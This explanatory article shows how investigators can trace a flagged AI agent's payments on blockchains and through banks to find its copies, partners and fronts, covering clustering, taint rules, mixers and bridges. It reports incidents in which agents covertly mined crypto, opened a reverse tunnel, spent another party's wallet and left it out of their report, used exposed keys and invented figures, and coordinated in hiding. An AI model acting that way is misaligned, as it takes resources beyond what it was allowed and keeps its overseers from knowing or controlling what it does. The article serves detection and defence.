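# Following a flagged AI agent's money to find its copies, partners and human accomplices

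## What it means to follow a flagged agent's money

Following an AI agent's money means recording where its payments and other assets go to find out who and what else is involved with it. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions of its own, such as opening web pages, running code, sending messages and, increasingly, paying for things. A flagged agent is one that a bank, an online platform, a developer or a public authority has marked for investigation because it gathers or moves assets without clear permission. Investigators can shut it down and seize what it holds, or leave it running for a while to see whom it pays.

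Leaving a suspect's account open to learn who draws on it is an old police tactic. The problem changes when the suspect is software. Suppose a payment company flags an agent that holds about $40,000 in digital dollars and rents servers through a prepaid cloud account. Over six weeks, the agent has paid three parties nobody recognises. Payee A receives $900 every Monday, Payee B received a single payment of $6,000, and Payee C has received eleven small payments so far, all at odd hours.

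Payee A might be a second copy of the agent that needs money for its own servers, or a company selling a weekly data feed. Payee B could be the person who opened the cloud account for the agent, or a freelancer who built a website and never asked who the client was. Payee C could be almost anything, including another agent.

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights. An instance, or copy, is one running process of a model, with its own memory and its own task. Many instances can run from the same weights at once, and most have nothing to do with one another. A partner agent is a different agent that knowingly works toward the flagged agent's goals, rather than just selling to it or buying from it. A front is a person or company whose name or identity documents the agent uses to hold accounts or sign contracts.

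A flagged agent differs from a human suspect mostly because it can run as several instances at once. Unlike arresting a fraudster, stopping one instance does not end the suspect's activity. The other instances keep running, and any copy that has the keys to the same money can still spend it.

### What an agent can hold, and who keeps the record

The $40,000 in the example is in a wallet. A wallet is a set of secret keys that control one or more addresses on a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly). The word can also mean the addresses themselves. The money is in a stablecoin, a digital token meant to match the value of a currency, usually the dollar.

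An agent can hold such a wallet with no bank and no named owner. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from the university-based Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) list the features of cryptocurrency that matter for AI. Payments are irreversible, programs can set the rules of settlement, and anyone can create an account and transfer funds without registration or identification. They see promise in agent payments that avoid the human-ownership model of ordinary finance, but the same feature worries them. They name "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining agents with cryptocurrency, and call finding out which such threats are realistic a research imperative. They conclude that AI and crypto are still in the very early stages of meaningful integration, and that crypto has little traction in payments generally.

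Marino and Juels (2025) go further in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, arguing that mere access to cryptocurrency should count as a dangerous capability in an AI model, since money buys the computing power a model needs to replicate itself. Ari Juels also co-edited the IC3 survey, so the two works are not independent. Much of the supporting infrastructure already exists, including software kits that give an agent a wallet and the x402 standard, which lets websites charge agents in stablecoins. Trust layers for agents on the Ethereum blockchain have also been proposed.

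Nobody can generally freeze an address or reverse a transfer on a blockchain, but Marino and Juels describe where control remains possible, which is useful to an investigator. Crypto has to connect to the ordinary economy somewhere, and the exchanges where people swap it for dollars often must identify their customers. Some stablecoin issuers can also block an address and freeze the tokens in it. Many holders keep their crypto with a custodial service, a company that holds funds for many customers in accounts it controls. The company can freeze a customer's balance and usually knows the customer's name, though the public ledger shows only the company's pooled addresses. Marino and Juels add that an agent could learn to avoid all of these points, for instance by choosing exchanges that check identities poorly.

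A holder of virtual currency who avoids exchangers and administrators has little duty to report anything. Allen and colleagues cite 2013 guidance from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, which treats both as money transmitters but leaves out ordinary users, including miners who spend what they have mined.

An agent cannot normally open a bank account, so it gets access to bank money through a person or a firm, using either a front's documents or a customer's login. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) relays an Axios report that large US banks have found unapproved agents in customer accounts, typically after the customer gave an assistant their password. Some of these agents attempted transactions, according to Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity*, and several banks now block agents or limit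 them to read-only access. These claims rest largely on unnamed bank sources. One of them, a senior official, said banks struggle to tell one agent from another, or an agent the customer authorised from one that has gone rogue. This complicates everything that follows, because a good share of flagged agents may turn out to be customers' budgeting assistants.

Cloud credit and paid accounts are also assets, though people tend to forget them. An agent with $5,000 of prepaid server time can run for months without spending from its wallet. It can also acquire more accounts while it runs. OpenAI has described a security evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside network providers and reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view. No one had authorized it to do either.

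| Asset | Record it leaves | Who keeps the record |
|---|---|---|
| Bank balance in the name of a person or firm | Identity documents, transfers with the other party's details, logins | The bank, and any data-sharing service in between |
| Crypto in the agent's own wallet | Time, amount and addresses of each transfer, without names (a few blockchains hide these too) | Anyone with a copy of the public ledger |
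| Crypto at a custodial service | Deposits and withdrawals on the ledger; each customer's share only in the company's books | The custodial service |
| Cloud credit | Payment method, registration details, login addresses, machines rented | The cloud provider |
| Paid accounts and access keys | Registration details, log of use | Each provider separately; the owner of a borrowed key may see the bill |

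In the running example, an investigator can immediately read the payments to A, B and C from any computer, but the payments don't include names. The cloud provider has the name on the cloud account, but the investigator needs the provider's cooperation or a legal order to get it, and the name may belong to a front.

### Acting at once or watching

If the investigators moved to stop the agent immediately, the stablecoin's issuer would freeze the $40,000, the cloud provider would suspend the account, and the developer would cut off access to the model if it runs on the developer's own machines. The known agent would stop that afternoon. Payee A would get nothing the following Monday, so the investigators would never see what A would have done with the money.

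The three addresses stay on the public ledger with everything they have sent and received, so investigators can still read that history after the freeze. But the flagged agent will make no new payments. The case for watching instead of freezing therefore depends on what those payments would add, such as a fourth payee or enough Monday payments to tell a subscription from an allowance. It would also help to see payee B cash out at an exchange that has B's name on record, but that might happen even after the agent is switched off.

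Acting against the agent ends the chance to watch it, but the downsides of waiting grow with time. The agent keeps doing whatever got it flagged, and it may earn more, rent more servers or start more copies. It may also move its money out of reach. An issuer can freeze the agent's stablecoins only while the agent still holds them. If the agent swaps them for bitcoin, which has no issuer, the investigator loses the chance to have the money frozen that way.

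How much watching the money could reveal depends heavily on who runs the model. If a company runs it on its own computers, the company can search its logs for other instances, and a money trail may add little. If the weights are free to download or have been stolen, copies can run on rented machines anywhere, and no single party has the logs. Payments for those machines may then be the best lead. Partner agents built on another company's model pose the same problem, even when the flagged agent's developer cooperates fully.

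There are also options between stopping the agent immediately and letting it run so that investigators can watch it. An issuer can prepare a freeze and hold it back. A cloud provider can cap the account's spending. Investigators can stop the agent and keep watching its payees, which is probably the natural compromise in the running example, though they would lose any further leads from the agent itself.

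### What agents have actually done

Agents have taken resources without permission in several documented cases, none of which looks quite like the example.

The first comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. It describes training an agent model named ROME by reinforcement learning, which means letting it attempt tasks many times and rewarding success. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised a burst of alerts about the team's training servers. The alerts showed attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an outside intruder or a badly configured server. But the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training logs and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent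 was calling tools and running code.

The agent had diverted graphics processors to mining cryptocurrency. In one instance it had also opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside the system that lets an outside machine reach back in. No prompt had asked for either, and the tasks did not require them. The firewall and the logs were enough for the researchers to work out what had happened. They then tightened the model's restrictions and changed its training, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*. Mined coins have to go to some address, but the researchers' account gives neither the address nor the amount.

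The other case involves a wallet and comes from OpenAI's own incident report, which several outlets quote. On 26 June 2026, a research model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family was in internal training. Its task was to update a crypto trading prototype and deploy contracts (small programs that run on a blockchain) on Sepolia, a test network for Ethereum developers. Deployment requires a network fee. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* reports that OpenAI had supplied no funded wallet and had not given the model permission to spend from an account it found for itself.

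The model first tried to get test tokens from free dispensers and failed. It then turned to recovery phrases, strings of words from which software can rebuild a wallet's keys, using some that are public knowledge among developers. It derived accounts from these phrases, checked 362 addresses and found one with enough test ether to proceed. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes the model's recorded reasoning, in which it briefly questioned whether using the funds was ethical, then concluded that they were "effectively abandoned" and worthless anyway. The model signed the transaction and left the source of the money out of its final report.

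The model was right that the tokens were worthless, since Sepolia tokens have no market value. It also didn't accumulate them. The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* notes that no tokens moved to another wallet and that the account paid only the network fees. If this was theft, it served the task OpenAI had set. The delay is more relevant to an investigator. OpenAI found the incident on 25 September, three months later, in a review of earlier model activity, although the payment had been on a public ledger the whole time. Anyone who looked it up would have seen a fee charged to a stranger's developer wallet, with nothing to connect it to OpenAI. Since anyone can derive the wallet's key, its use is very weak evidence of who used it.

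Delays of this kind seem to be common. According to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, the wallet case was one of four incidents that OpenAI published together in October 2026, and the company had discovered three of them only in August or September, though all dated from June. OpenAI's reporting page then listed 19 incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes an earlier batch, including one in which a model searched for exposed access keys to look up some earnings figures, used the keys without authorisation, and invented the figures when the keys did not help. OpenAI cautions that its reports do not indicate how often such incidents happen.

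Marino and Juels collect several examples of agents whose owners deliberately gave them wallets. Terminal of Truths promoted a joke token it held until its holding was worth over $1 million. Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker slipped commands to AIxbt and got it to send $100,000 in ether. None of these was a flagged agent with a hidden network, but the last two are relevant to payee B and the unexplained $6,000 because they show that a large payment to a stranger can be a mistake or a theft from the agent.

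As of early December 2026, there is no public case of investigators mapping a network of AI agents by following its funds. Where they have reconstructed networks, they used other traces. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face worked together on a secret message board. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how researchers used a dormant German wiki's edit history to piece together the posts that agents had left there. The closest candidate for a case based on funds is a malicious agent that was recruiting other agents for a cryptomining operation, reported on 26 October in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Mining pays out to an address, so that operation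 should have a money trail. For now, evidence on how well such trails work has to come from cases with human suspects.

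## How payments are turned into links between accounts

An investigator traces a flagged agent's money by starting from one address the agent uses and listing every payment into and out of it. In the running example, the list contains payees A, B and C, along with whoever first funded the wallet. The investigator then makes the same list for each of those addresses, and for the addresses they deal with. Together, the lists form a graph in which addresses are points and payments are arrows labelled with their amount and time.

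A raw graph overstates the number of parties, because anyone can create as many addresses as they like. *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (Schnoering, Bresson and Vazirgiannis, 2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to group the addresses that seem to belong to one user (address clustering), redraw the arrows between users, and then add outside information such as names. *Watch Your Back* (2022) presents a method that traces payments backwards as well as forwards from the starting addresses, because forward tracing alone misses some relationships. Tracing forwards from payee A shows where the weekly $900 ends up, and tracing backwards shows who else pays A.

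In *Showing the Receipts*, Cable, Gray and McCoy (2024) used a single unlabelled Bitcoin cluster to find ransomware payments, which criminals demand after locking a victim's files. Earlier research had examined payments to Conti, a ransomware group, and found that over 70% came from this cluster. Cable, Gray and McCoy followed the cluster's other outgoing payments and found 465 more addresses that had probably received ransoms, worth $401 million in total. They also found 76 payments that a public database already listed, which is decent evidence that the method works.

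The best-connected cluster probably belonged to a negotiator who pays ransoms for victims, and to a trading desk the negotiator used. An investigator who assumed it belonged to the ringleader would have accused someone who was helping the victims.

### Grouping the addresses that one party controls

The rules for grouping addresses depend on how a blockchain records funds. *Heuristic-Based Address Clustering in Cardano Blockchain* (Chegenizadeh, Rafati Niya and Tessone, 2025) compares Bitcoin to cash. A Bitcoin wallet holds separate pieces of fixed value. Each payment spends whole pieces, called inputs, and any excess returns to the sender as change, often at a new address. Ethereum works more like a bank, with one running balance per account. The agent's stablecoins would normally be on an Ethereum-type blockchain, so the two Bitcoin rules below matter mainly if the agent swaps into bitcoin.

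**Inputs spent together.** The oldest rule is to group all addresses whose coins are spent in the same transaction. The spender needs the secret key for every input, so one party presumably holds all the keys. The original Bitcoin paper made this observation. *How to Peel a Million* (Kappos, Yousaf and colleagues) cites a test on 37,585 real wallets whose contents had leaked through a software flaw. In that test, this rule alone could link more than 69% of a wallet's addresses on average.

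The rule fails when several people build one transaction together, each signing for their own coins. This is called a CoinJoin, and people use it to hide who paid whom. Schnoering and colleagues ran standard clustering rules, without any CoinJoin safeguard, on 500 of these transactions. The rules merged every pair of strangers they should have kept apart. A single false merge can also link many addresses outside the transaction, because it joins everything already attached to either address.

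Investigators can screen for clusters that contain a CoinJoin. Kappos and colleagues trained a classifier on 120 clusters, half of which contained one, and it sorted 89% of them correctly. It still wrongly classified 6 of the 60 clusters with a CoinJoin as belonging to a single owner, while a widely used detection tool did so for 12.

**Change addresses.** Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues popularised a second rule in *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013). If exactly one of the addresses receiving money in a transaction has never appeared before, the rule treats it as the sender's change address. Suppose the agent uses a piece worth 10 bitcoin to pay a shop 2, and the other 8 go to a new address. The rule assigns the 8 to the agent, so an investigator can follow them through later purchases. Analysts call such a series of payments a peel chain.

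But recipients use new addresses too. If a freelancer gives the agent a new address and the agent's change goes to an old one, the rule labels the freelancer's address as the agent's. In the running example, this error could mislabel payee B, a stranger, as another of the agent's wallets.

Kappos and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took 60 clusters whose ownership Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, had verified, and expanded them with several versions of the change rule. With the Meiklejohn version, 51.64% of the added transactions belonged to somebody else. A similar rule, also from 2013, did worse, at 64.19%. Bitcoin had changed a lot since then, which probably explains part of the error.

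Their own version had an error rate of 0.02%. It relies on patterns in how wallet software builds transactions, such as the format of its addresses and whether it lists the change first or last, and it follows a chain of payments only while those patterns stay the same. I would not expect the same error rate for a flagged agent.

 

The test counted an addition as wrong only if Chainalysis had already labelled it as belonging to someone else, so mistaken additions without a label counted as correct. All 60 clusters belonged to services, which tend to pay by script and therefore have regular payment habits. These habits identify the software more than its owner, so two unrelated agents built with the same wallet kit would look alike.

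Clustering in general did worse in the newest test against known owners. Schnoering and colleagues used transactions involving exchanges, marketplaces and other named entities to check whether each method correctly joined or separated pairs of addresses. They also re-ran a method from Malte Möser and Arvind Narayanan's *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2022), which trains a model to estimate whether each merge is sound and blocks the doubtful ones. Schnoering and colleagues' own hybrid method starts from the standard clusters and splits them where a neural network finds the addresses too dissimilar.

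| Method | Pairs wrongly joined | Pairs wrongly kept apart | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | 22.7% | 15.8% | 59.2% |
| Möser and Narayanan, re-run | 22.4% | 17.8% | 57.6% |
| Hybrid | 8.8% | 25.5% | 67.6% |

Balanced accuracy averages the success rate on pairs with the same owner and the success rate on pairs with different owners, so guessing would score 50%. The standard rules joined 65.3% of all pairs, which means about one in three of the links they drew was false. The hybrid method produced fewer false links but missed more true ones. These pairs came from transactions with at least two labelled addresses, where confusion is probably more common than elsewhere, so the error rates may be higher than an investigator would usually see. They are still far too high for a cluster alone to prove common ownership.

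Commercial tracing firms seem to make the opposite trade, missing more links in exchange for reporting fewer false ones. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) compared Chainalysis's labels with the records of three illicit services that police had seized. Fewer than 0.5% of the labels were false positives, but accuracy ranged from 24.54% to 94.85% depending on the service, and coverage changed over time. An investigator can therefore put a fair amount of trust in a link that such a firm reports for a service like these, but much less in the absence of one.

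**Reuse of exchange deposit addresses.** Ethereum accounts have no inputs to spend together and no change, so Friedhelm Victor proposed other rules for linking them in *Address Clustering Heuristics for Ethereum* (2020). One rule relies on how exchanges handle deposits. An exchange typically gives each customer a personal deposit address, then moves the money from there into its main wallet. If two accounts send money to the same deposit address, they probably belong to the same customer.

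This rule goes wrong when a customer shares its deposit address with others. Suppose payee A sells a data feed and has its clients pay directly into its exchange account. The rule would then merge the agent with every other client of the feed, making the subscribers look like a network of copies.

Ethereum accounts that receive ether for fees from the same sender may have the same owner. The network charges its fees in ether, so a new account that holds only stablecoins normally cannot move them until somebody sends it a little ether. *LOCARD* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit, grouping laundering addresses whose money came from the same earlier addresses, up to three steps back.

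This rule can link strangers, because many unrelated accounts receive money from the same source. An exchange sends ether to thousands of unrelated customers, and some wallet services pay the fees for all their users. The rule is more useful when the common sender is a private account that funds few others. Even then, the sender could be an employer or a friend, and shared funding among AI agents has additional explanations specific to them. The Bitcoin error rates above do not apply to these Ethereum rules.

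Other blockchains need their own rules. On Cardano, Chegenizadeh and colleagues had to leave out inputs that a program controls, since anyone who meets the program's conditions can spend them. They could also use a link that Bitcoin lacks, merging addresses that assign their staking rights (a claim to rewards for helping to run the network) to the same key.

### How much of a payment counts as the suspect's money

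Even if investigators know who owns every account, they can't tell from a running balance which money went out first once an account has received money from several sources. They therefore adopt a rule for attributing the money to its sources. Taint is the share of a balance that counts as coming from a given source under that rule.

Suppose a wallet receives 6 marked coins, which investigators know came from the flagged agent, and then 4 clean ones. It sends 5 coins to one person and later 5 to another.

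| Rule | Marked coins in the first payment | Marked coins in the second payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Proportional | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| First in, first out | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Last in, first out | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The poison rule counts the whole balance as marked if any coin in it is, so the 6 marked coins become 10. The proportional rule counts 60% of each payment as marked, the same share as in the wallet. First-in-first-out assumes that the oldest coins leave first, so the first payment takes 5 marked coins and the second takes the last marked coin and the 4 clean ones. Last-in-first-out assumes that the newest coins leave first, so the first payment takes the 4 clean coins and 1 marked coin, and the second takes the other 5 marked coins.

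The choice of rule greatly affects how much of an innocent recipient's money counts as tainted, even when the recipient's behavior is the same. Say the first payment went to a web designer who already had 95 clean coins. Under the poison rule, all 100 coins are now tainted, as is anything the designer buys with them. Under the proportional rule, 3 of the 100 are tainted. Under first-in-first-out, 5 are tainted, but only 1 would be if the wallet had paid the other person first.

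The poison rule is useful for listing accounts to look at because it misses nothing downstream, but it is a poor basis for freezing money because the tainted total keeps growing. The proportional rule keeps the total at 6 but spreads small traces over many people. First-in-first-out taints fewer people, but its results depend on the order of payments, which a suspect can arrange.

With Bitcoin, it is sometimes unnecessary to choose a rule. If the 6 marked and 4 clean coins arrive as separate pieces, the wallet can make the first payment of 5 from the marked piece alone and get 1 back. Anyone can then see that the first payment was entirely marked. A rule is needed only when the wallet combines the leftover 1 with the clean 4.

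Courts see tracing results that depend on these conventions. Reed Smith's *English High Court grants freezing and disclosure orders* describes a 2026 fraud case in which a claimant had transferred about 32 bitcoin, worth around €2.6 million. The claimant's investigators used last-in-first-out to trace all of the lost assets, but where a wallet also held other people's money, a different rule could have led to other recipients.

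### Where the public trail stops

A trail can survive many transfers. *Tracing the Shadows* (2026) follows one theft in which the money passed through 31 addresses in four layers, all of them visible. Swapping one token for another on the same blockchain does not end the trail either, but it can stop investigators from getting the money frozen. *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (2026) followed 1,832 thefts for up to 15 transfers each and found that the money mostly came in as stablecoins and left as ether, which has no issuer to freeze it.

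The trail stops at a custodial service because a later withdrawal comes out of the company's pool, and nothing on the ledger ties it to the deposit. Applying a taint rule across the pool would mark thousands of unrelated customers. Kappos and colleagues point out that some smaller services operate through accounts at large exchanges, so they look like the exchange on the ledger.

Mixing services pool money on purpose, and some are run by an operator who may keep records. *Mixed Signals* analyses data from one such service, BestMixer, and reports that users hid their internet address in only 61% of transactions. If police seize a mixer's computers, they may therefore be able to follow a trail that had ended there. A CoinJoin among strangers may leave no comparable records.

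Transfers between blockchains are a more recent problem. A bridge takes in coins on one blockchain and pays out on another, and *Tracing the Shadows* notes that the first blockchain may record only that someone used the bridge. According to *ConneX* (2025), this has forced analysts to stop tracing funds at the bridge. Global Ledger (2026), a tracing company, calculates that over $2.01 billion in stolen funds went through bridges in 2025, more than three times the amount that went through mixers and privacy protocols.

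How easily an analyst can trace a payment across a bridge between blockchains depends on what the bridge records. *LOCARD* tried to match payments going from Bitcoin to Ethereum and ranked the correct match first in only 15% of cases and among the top ten in 72%. A simple rule did exactly as well. *Bridging the Opacity* (2026) gets more reliable matches by reading the notes and transaction numbers that THORChain, a popular service for such swaps, keeps for its own use. In one case it matched a deposit of 14.165 ether to two payouts, of 5.979506 and 8.185494 ether, which add up exactly to the deposit. A search for a single payout of the same size would have missed both.

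Money is hardest to trace once it is converted to cash. The head of the cryptocurrency unit at the Brooklyn District Attorney's Office told ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, that the unit keeps tracing stolen savings to services in Ukraine that swap crypto for cash. The unit often can't trace the money further because its tools don't show which business runs a service or where it is.

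A legal request can supply some of the information missing from the ledger. An exchange can say which customer it credited with a deposit, what documents the customer supplied, and where the customer later sent the money. A bank can identify the other party to each transfer. The law firm Davis Polk describes a case in which the plaintiff traced stolen cryptocurrency into a pooled wallet at the exchange Binance, and discusses court orders that compel platforms to disclose information. In the English case above, the claimant obtained a disclosure order against the exchange Huobi on the same day as the freezing order, without advance notice.

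Such records can be useful years later. In 2021, US investigators arrested Roman Sterlingov, alleging that he ran a mixing service called Bitcoin Fog. Kappos and colleagues describe a main piece of the evidence, a 2011 payment that led to Bitcoin Fog from the exchange Mt. Gox, where Sterlingov had an account in his real name. The ledger had kept the payments for ten years, and the exchange's records identified him. If payee B cashed out through an exchange, a request to that exchange could identify the account holder in the same way. It could not show whether that person was acting for the agent, for someone else, or for themselves.

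### How the trail faded after the Bybit theft

The theft from Bybit on 21 February 2025 is the best-documented example of a trail becoming harder to follow over time. North Korean hackers took about 500,000 ether, worth $1.4 billion to $1.5 billion. The case differs greatly from that of an agent with $40,000, because the thieves were experienced launderers, and exchanges and tracing firms around the world were looking for the money. CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation* estimates that they laundered at least $160 million within 48 hours.

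Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, published running totals, which ForkLog (2025), ForkLog's *Ben Zhou* (2025) and CoinDesk (2025) reported. *Bybit hack update* (Poddar, 2025) gives dollar amounts for late May, which the table converts into shares of $1.4 billion.

| Date in 2025 | Still traceable | Gone dark | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | 77% | 20% | 3% |
| 20 March | 88.87% | 7.59% | 3.54% |
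| 21 April | 68.57% | 27.59% | 3.84% |
| 27 May | about 50% | about 46% | about 4.5% |

The traceable share rose at first. Roughly $170 million became traceable again between 4 and 20 March, perhaps because investigators matched swaps they initially could not. By 4 March the thieves had converted 83% of the ether into bitcoin, spread over 6,954 wallets. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* suggests that North Korean hackers favour bitcoin because its separate pieces are harder to follow than Ethereum's balances.

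Mixers caused the later fall. Zhou reported on 20 March that the thieves had started using them, and a month later another 20% of the money, about $280 million, could no longer be traced. By then, according to ForkLog's April report, 944 bitcoin worth about $90 million had gone through Wasabi, a wallet that performs CoinJoins. The ledger still held every earlier payment, but investigators could no longer connect those payments to the next ones.

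The May figures are less reliable, because Poddar values 966 bitcoin sent through Wasabi at $247.5 million, more than double their value at ForkLog's April rate. The overall trend is still clear enough. The Defiant's undated report *Over 60% of Assets Stolen in Bybit’s $1.5 Billion Hack* cites Bybit's bounty website as showing that more than $868 million can no longer be traced. Crowdfund Insider's *North Korea’s Crypto Theft Machine Shows No Signs of Slowing* (2026) cites an estimate by the tracing firm Elliptic that the thieves laundered over $1 billion within six months.

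Public help did little to slow this down. Bybit offered rewards for tips, but only 70 of the 5,443 it had received by April were valid, according to BitDegree's *Bybit CEO Says Hack Trail Is Not Cold*.

Even when almost 89% of the money was traceable, exchanges and other companies had frozen less than 4% of it. In August 2026, almost eighteen months after the theft, Bybit (2026) reported that about $48.4 million had been recovered and another $30.5 million was frozen at more than 28 exchanges and custodians. Together, that is a little over 5% of the stolen money. Bybit also reported that German authorities had dismantled eXch, an exchange that handled some of the money, and that German and Swiss authorities had disrupted the mixer Cryptomixer. If those operations produced customer records like BestMixer's, investigators could trace some of the money they lost track of in 2025.

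## Telling copies and partners from ordinary customers and suppliers

Investigators who trace a payment learn whom the flagged agent paid, but not what the payment was for. Agents often buy things from each other. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes an agent that buys market data from a second agent, requests an analysis from a third, pays to have a trade executed, and stores its records with another service. Tracing the first agent's money would turn up all of these sellers, though none is its copy or partner.

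A counterparty can have at least six roles, and each of them has a lookalike.

| Role | Payments to expect | What else could look like this |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | Starting money from the agent or its funder, then spending on servers and model access | A company's fleet of agents with one treasury |
| Partner agent | Money with no visible service in return, or payments that cover the flagged agent's costs | A supplier whose service leaves no public record |
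| Supplier | Payments from several unrelated payers, which the supplier spends elsewhere | A partner that also sells to others |
| Customer | Payments into the agent's wallet, often at a fixed price | A copy passing on its earnings |
| Victim | One or a few payments into the agent's wallet, then no further contact | A customer who bought once |
| Unrelated user of the same service | No direct payment, only an exchange, funder or payment processor in common | A copy that never pays the agent directly |

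Payees A, B and C have only received money, so none of them looks like the agent's customer or victim. To choose among the other roles, an investigator needs to know what ordinary agent payments look like. The first large measurements of these payments came out in 2026.

### What ordinary agent payments look like

Most of this evidence concerns x402, the standard for charging agents in stablecoins. An agent asks a website for something that costs money, such as one database query. The website replies with the web status code 402, "Payment Required", and its payment terms. The agent signs an authorisation for the amount, usually in the stablecoin USDC. A third party, called the facilitator, submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the network fee.

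Because the facilitator pays the fee, a new account needs no ether, which removes one of the clues from the last section. The facilitator also appears on the ledger as the sender of the transaction, so an analyst who overlooked its role would merge all of its clients into one group.

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136,708,672 x402 payments on Base, a blockchain in the Ethereum family, over the 280 days from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. The payments totaled $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each. The researchers then sorted them by whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets.

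| Category | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet pays itself, or all the money stays in a closed loop | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Internal: payer and payee belong to the same linked cluster, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | 16.82% |
| Unattributed: the money reaches someone outside any cluster they could identify | 15.02% | 29.09% |

In Ling and colleagues' study, three wallets that repeatedly paid themselves account for almost all of the fictitious payments, and nothing suggests a network of rogue agents. Public rankings order services by number of payments, and some crypto tokens are marketed on payment volume, so there is a reason to inflate the count. Doing so costs almost nothing. Ling and colleagues estimate that all 136.7 million payments cost about $355,000 in network fees, which the facilitators paid. An investigator who finds a flagged agent inside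 a dense cluster of wallets may therefore have found someone inflating their statistics.

The unattributed payments are not all ordinary purchases either. Only $187,861 can be shown to have reached a service in the main public catalogue. Ling and colleagues also trained a classifier on human judgements of 438 payers, and it rated 87.82% of the payers in this category as behaving like manufactured traffic. They treat that figure as an estimate because the people who judged the payers may have shared a stereotype of what fake activity looks like.

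In a newer count, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found even smaller payments. *The Web4 Agent Economy* reports 11.64 million x402 payments on Base in 30 days, from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers. They totaled $639,049, an average of about five cents each. The flagged agent's payments of $900 and $6,000 are far above this average, so they are probably not x402 purchases, but Payee C's small payments could be x402 purchases.

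### Shared funders and the return of value

Analysts already had tests for fake trading on exchanges and for people who open many accounts to collect giveaways. These tests flag automated activity, repeated or round amounts, accounts that start together, and accounts with a common funder. Ling and colleagues explain why most of these tests fail for agents. An honest agent is a bot, so it can pay at high speed and at any hour. A data service that charges $0.001 per request will receive thousands of identical payments. And companies that hold wallets for other people's agents often top them up from one treasury, so hundreds of unrelated customers can share a funder.

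A shared funder is therefore not enough to show that one party controls two wallets. Ling and colleagues rely mainly on where the money ends up. They map the x402 payments, the transfers that funded the payers, and any money the payees pass on. They group wallets that share a funder only if that funder pays almost nobody outside the group, which keeps exchanges and other busy addresses from linking unrelated wallets. Then they check whether the money leaves the group or returns to where it started.

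A wallet company has a good reason to fund many agents from one treasury, but no obvious reason to collect what a seller earned from those agents and send it back to the treasury. In the cluster around a payment service called lnpay, one funder started 337 wallets with either $50 or $40 each. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single collecting address, which returned 98.34% of the $415,765 it received to the funder. Ling and colleagues still classed these payments as internal rather than fictitious, because a little money left the cluster. They make no claim about the operator's intent or any business it may do off the ledger.

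The only evidence for some of the internal clusters is a shared funder. Excluding these clusters lowers the combined share of fictitious and internal payments from 84.98% to 72.38%, so the main finding doesn't depend on them.

In the running example, suppose payee A sends most of its weekly $900 back to the address that first funded the flagged agent. An ordinary data supplier would be unlikely to do that, and a refund would normally match one earlier payment and go back to the payer. Common control of both accounts would be the better explanation, though the controller could be a person or a company.

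If the money does not come back, payee A could still be a copy. Ling and colleagues built their test to find fake volume, and a copy needs money to spend. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) sets out three ways in which an agent's copies could handle money:

- Each copy has its own wallet and keeps everything it earns. Nothing returns, so the test would miss it.
- All copies use one wallet. The test is unnecessary, because they spend with the same keys.
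- Each copy has its own wallet but pays a share of any surplus into a second wallet that it shares with the developer. The test could pick this up once there is a surplus.

### Timing and purchases of computing power

Regular payments are weak evidence about an agent's relationship with a payee. A scheduled agent may pay at exactly the same time every week, so payee A's Monday payments could equally be for a subscription or an allowance.

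Whether payments follow a daily rhythm is more informative. Ling and colleagues measured how much each payer's activity rises and falls over 24 hours, where 0 means a constant rate around the clock. The median was 0.79 for payers of services in the public catalogue, 0.12 for payers in the linked clusters, and 0.08 for payers in the fictitious category. Payments that follow a working day probably come from human demand. But the comparison covers only payers with at least 50 payments, and the flagged agent has paid C eleven times, so the odd hours of those payments don't mean much yet.

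The evidence is stronger when several accounts do something unusual at the same moment. In one cluster, 70% of the payers made their first payment on the same day. The three wallets that paid themselves all stopped within two seconds of each other. Another cluster's collecting address got its money back 16 seconds after funding a payer.

Abandoning a wallet after one use is common and is not in itself a reason for suspicion. Of all x402 payers, 72.64% were active on only one day, compared with about 2% in the fictitious and internal categories, where one operator ran wallets in bulk.

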